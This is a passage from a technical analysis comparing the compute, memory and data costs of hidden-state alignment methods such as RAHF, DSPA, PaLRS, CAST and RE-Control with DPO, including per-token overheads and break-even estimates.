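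RAHF's first stage trains all the weights. The Dual variant trains two models for two passes each, one model on chosen responses and the other on rejected ones. The SCIT variant trains one model for two passes, but it processes both responses in each pair under both instructions. Each variant then trains a LoRA to fit the hidden states.

The next table shows the estimated total operations per preference pair, in multiples of $P$ times the number of tokens in a prompt and response. The estimates assume that each part of the divided dataset had 20,000 pairs, about a third of UltraFeedback.

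| Method | First stage | Fitting hidden states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA | 36 | none | 36 |
| RAHF-Dual | 24 | at most 10 | at most 34 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 48 | at most 4 | at most 52 |

So Dual needs about as many operations as DPO, and SCIT needs up to 1.4 times as many. DPO's total would rise to 48 if it included training the reference model, which was also Dual's "good guy" model. It would fall to 28 if Liu and colleagues had computed the reference probabilities once and stored them. Neither change would give RAHF a large advantage.

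RAHF needs much more memory than LoRA DPO. Its first stage trains all the model's weights, which takes about 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model by the same rule. LoRA DPO needs 14 GB for the frozen weights, or 28 GB if it keeps a separate reference model. Using LoRA in RAHF's first stage might remove most of this disadvantage, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying it.

RAHF avoids the compute that its paper's PPO baseline used to train all the weights of both the reward model and the language model, but so does DPO.

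### DSPA's savings and the cost of its SAEs

DSPA builds its table of features using only forward passes. Wedgwood and colleagues estimate that RAHF-SCIT needs 4.47 times as many operations. On Gemma-2-9B, with one H200 GPU, building the table took 46 minutes and used up to 33.1 GB of memory. RAHF took 8 hours and 50 minutes, 11.5 times as long, and used up to 140.8 GB, almost all of the GPU's memory.

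They suggest that padding and other overheads explain why the gap in time is so much larger than the gap in operations. Another explanation is that their formula assumes 2,000 tokens for each prompt and response in DSPA, but at most 768 in RAHF. Using 768 for both raises the estimated ratio from 4.47 to 11.6, almost exactly the measured gap in time. The close match may be partly luck, since real responses vary in length, but DSPA's advantage over RAHF is probably larger than they estimate.

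DSPA's advantage over DPO is harder to judge. Wedgwood and colleagues estimate that one pass of DPO needs 3.2 times as many operations as DSPA. In practice, DPO on Qwen3-8B took nearly 12 hours on four L40S GPUs, while DSPA took about a fifteenth as long on one, or about a sixtieth of the GPU time. Much of that difference must come from hardware and software, and they say the comparison isn't a controlled benchmark. They list no LoRA settings for DPO. A LoRA version could fit on one of these GPUs and would probably narrow the gap.

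None of these figures include the SAEs. Wedgwood and colleagues started from public SAEs and fine-tuned them with two passes over both the chosen and rejected conversations in HH-RLHF. If conversations in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback averaged 300 tokens, with half the tokens in the prompt, the model would process about 190 million tokens for this fine-tuning and about 46 million to build the table. Including the fine-tuning, DSPA would take about five times as much compute, which is more than one pass of DPO.

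Developers can reuse the SAEs for other preference datasets, so counting all of the SAEs' training compute against one table of results overstates the compute the methods need. Some developers could also skip fine-tuning the SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the public and fine-tuned SAEs led to the same average score (2.73) on a version of MT-Bench with a cheaper judge. But on Gemma-2-9B, using the public SAEs lowered the main method's score from 3.48 to 3.04.

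### PaLRS in 25 seconds

La Cava and Tagarelli report that aligning Llama 8B took about 25 seconds with PaLRS and 2,444 seconds with DPO, or 98 times as long. SimPO took about 57 times as long as PaLRS.

The DPO time is for the dataset size that gave the best score. PaLRS used 100 pairs. If DPO used 10,000, both methods took about a quarter of a second per pair, and the whole speedup came from using less data. The comparison may still understate PaLRS's advantage, because DPO's batch sizes imply it ran on eight GPUs and PaLRS may have used fewer.

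The 25 seconds also appear to leave out the search for good settings. Suppose a developer computes vectors for 20 random sets of pairs and tests each at five strengths, with each test taking 20 seconds. Computing the vectors takes 500 seconds and testing them takes 2,000, so the search takes about as long as one DPO run. DPO needs tuning too, and running it with nine different settings would take about six hours. With tuning included for both methods, PaLRS would be about 9 times faster than DPO, rather than 98 times.

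### CAST's hidden search costs

CAST needs a long search to produce its small controllers. For the film review task, Zhang and colleagues zeroed 160 attention heads one at a time and generated continuations for 300 prompts each time, or 48,000 in total. They then trained on only 1,024 preference pairs.

The whole process took about 2,448 seconds on an H100 GPU, although GPT-2-large has fewer than a billion parameters. Searching for the best layers took 2,343 seconds for BiPO and 2,410 seconds for LoReFT. Zhang and colleagues give no training time for DPO because they downloaded the DPO models, but one pass through 1,024 pairs with a model this small would probably take a minute or two.

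The search was also large for question answering. On Qwen2-7B, it covered 224 heads and 300 questions, with two answers scored each time, or about 134,000 forward passes. Training on 240 pairs took fewer than 2,000.

For summarisation, most of the compute went to training. Training the 16 candidate controllers separately takes 8 to 16 times as many operations as one pass of LoRA DPO over the same 8,192 pairs, depending on which layers the heads are in and whether the developer stores the reference scores. Testing the controllers on 40 posts, at six strengths and in both answer orders, adds 7,680 verdicts.

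Much of this work was research into which heads matter, and a developer might find a way to choose them with less compute. But until someone shows that a shorter search works as well, the full search counts toward the compute the method requires.

### The extra cost of each generated token

A retrained model generates text at its normal speed. This is true of RAHF as well as DPO, because developers can add RAHF's final LoRA to the original weights before deployment.

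Some edits can also become part of the weights. PaLRS adds the same vector at every token, which is equivalent to adding a bias to a layer. CAST's low-rank controllers multiply an attention head's output $h$ by a matrix. If $M$ is the matrix through which that head writes to the hidden state, then

$$M(h+\alpha BAh)=(M+\alpha MBA)\,h.$$

A developer can therefore replace $M$ with $M+\alpha MBA$ and remove the controller without changing the model's output, apart from rounding. This works only for the version of CAST that edits every token, since the prompt-only version must switch off once generation starts. The merged controller is a small change to the weights, much like LoRA.

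DSPA and RE-Control can't merge this way because their edits depend on the current state in more complicated ways. DSPA encodes each new state into about 16,000 features. RE-Control runs its value function forward and backward at every gradient step, and 30 steps with a 34-million-parameter value function take about 4 billion operations.

| Edit | Extra operations per token | Increase over normal generation | Can merge into the weights |
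|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | none after merging | 0% | Yes |
| PaLRS | about 4,000 | under 0.001% | Yes, as a bias |
| CAST, summarisation with LION | about 16,000 | under 0.001% | Yes, if it edits every token |
| DSPA, Gemma-2-9B | about 120 million | 0.6% | No |
| RE-Control, Vicuna-7B, 30 steps | about 4 billion | 29% | No |
| RE-Control, Vicuna-7B, 100 steps | about 14 billion | 97% | No |

These estimates are based on the sizes of the networks. Actual slowdowns could be larger because RE-Control's steps must run one after another, and GPUs handle long chains of small calculations inefficiently.

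Setting up RE-Control also takes a lot of compute. According to Kanai and colleagues, training its value function took 349,000 prompts on one dataset. The unedited model must answer each prompt, and a reward model then scores the answer. If each prompt and its answer total 300 tokens and both models have 7 billion parameters, collecting this data takes about $2.9\times10^{18}$ operations. Training all the weights of Vicuna-7B with DPO on 48 million tokens would take about $2.7\times10^{18}$. RE-Control may therefore save no compute at either stage, though collecting the data needs much less memory than full fine-tuning.

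### When the savings run out

An edit that is cheap to create can still cost more than DPO if the model generates enough text. Suppose a developer trains all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 48 million tokens, roughly one pass through UltraFeedback. At $8P$ operations per token, this takes

$$8\times(8\times10^{9})\times(4.8\times10^{7})\approx3.1\times10^{18}$$

operations. Now suppose the alternative is an edit that costs nothing to create but adds 10% to the cost of generation. Generating a token normally takes $1.6\times10^{10}$ operations, so the edit adds $1.6\times10^{9}$. The saving is gone after about 1.9 billion tokens, or 6.4 million answers of 300 tokens each.

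The model's size cancels out of this calculation. If DPO trains on $T$ tokens and the edit adds a fraction $f$ to the cost of generation, the break-even point is

$$n=\frac{8PT}{2Pf}=\frac{4T}{f}.$$

With LoRA, DPO takes $6P$ operations per token, so the break-even point falls to $3T/f$, about 1.4 billion tokens in this example. With DSPA's overhead of 0.6%, the break-even point against full DPO would be about 30 billion tokens, before subtracting the compute used to build its table. An edit that merges into the weights has no break-even point.

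A busy chatbot could quickly reach the break-even point of 1.9 billion generated tokens, but a researcher testing a few thousand prompts never would. Measured in money rather than compute, the break-even point would probably come sooner, because GPUs usually perform fewer operations per second when generating text than when training. Tuning DPO over nine full runs would delay it to about 17 billion tokens, if the edit needed no tuning of its own.

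Answer length also affects compute. Wedgwood and colleagues found that DSPA made the Gemma models' AlpacaEval answers slightly shorter. Shortening answers by even 1% would save more compute than DSPA's extra calculations use.

### Reversibility, personalisation and data

An H100 that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would finish the DPO run above in about two hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, avoiding that run saves about $6. Real runs can cost several times more, as Wedgwood and colleagues' 48 GPU-hours suggest, but for models of this size the cost of computation alone rarely justifies choosing a worse method. Avoiding training matters more to someone whose GPU can run the model but not train it.

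Hidden-state edits are also easy to reverse, but this is mainly an advantage over full fine-tuning, because an unmerged LoRA offers much of the same flexibility.

Small edits have a clearer advantage when one model has to serve many different preferences. A LoRA with 8 million parameters takes up about 16 MB, while a CAST controller with 8,192 parameters takes up about 16 KB. For a hundred preference settings, either is easy to store. For a million users, each with their own settings, the LoRAs would need 16 TB and the controllers only 16 GB. But CAST's search would take far too much compute to repeat for every user, so an averaging method like PaLRS would suit this case better.

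The saving in data could be worth much more than the saving in computation. If human labels cost $1 per preference pair, using 100 pairs instead of 10,000 saves $9,900. This matters most in specialised fields, where expert labels are expensive and public datasets may not exist. La Cava and Tagarelli mention one such field, medicine, as a possible use. The saving matters less for general chat, because developers can download UltraFeedback for free.
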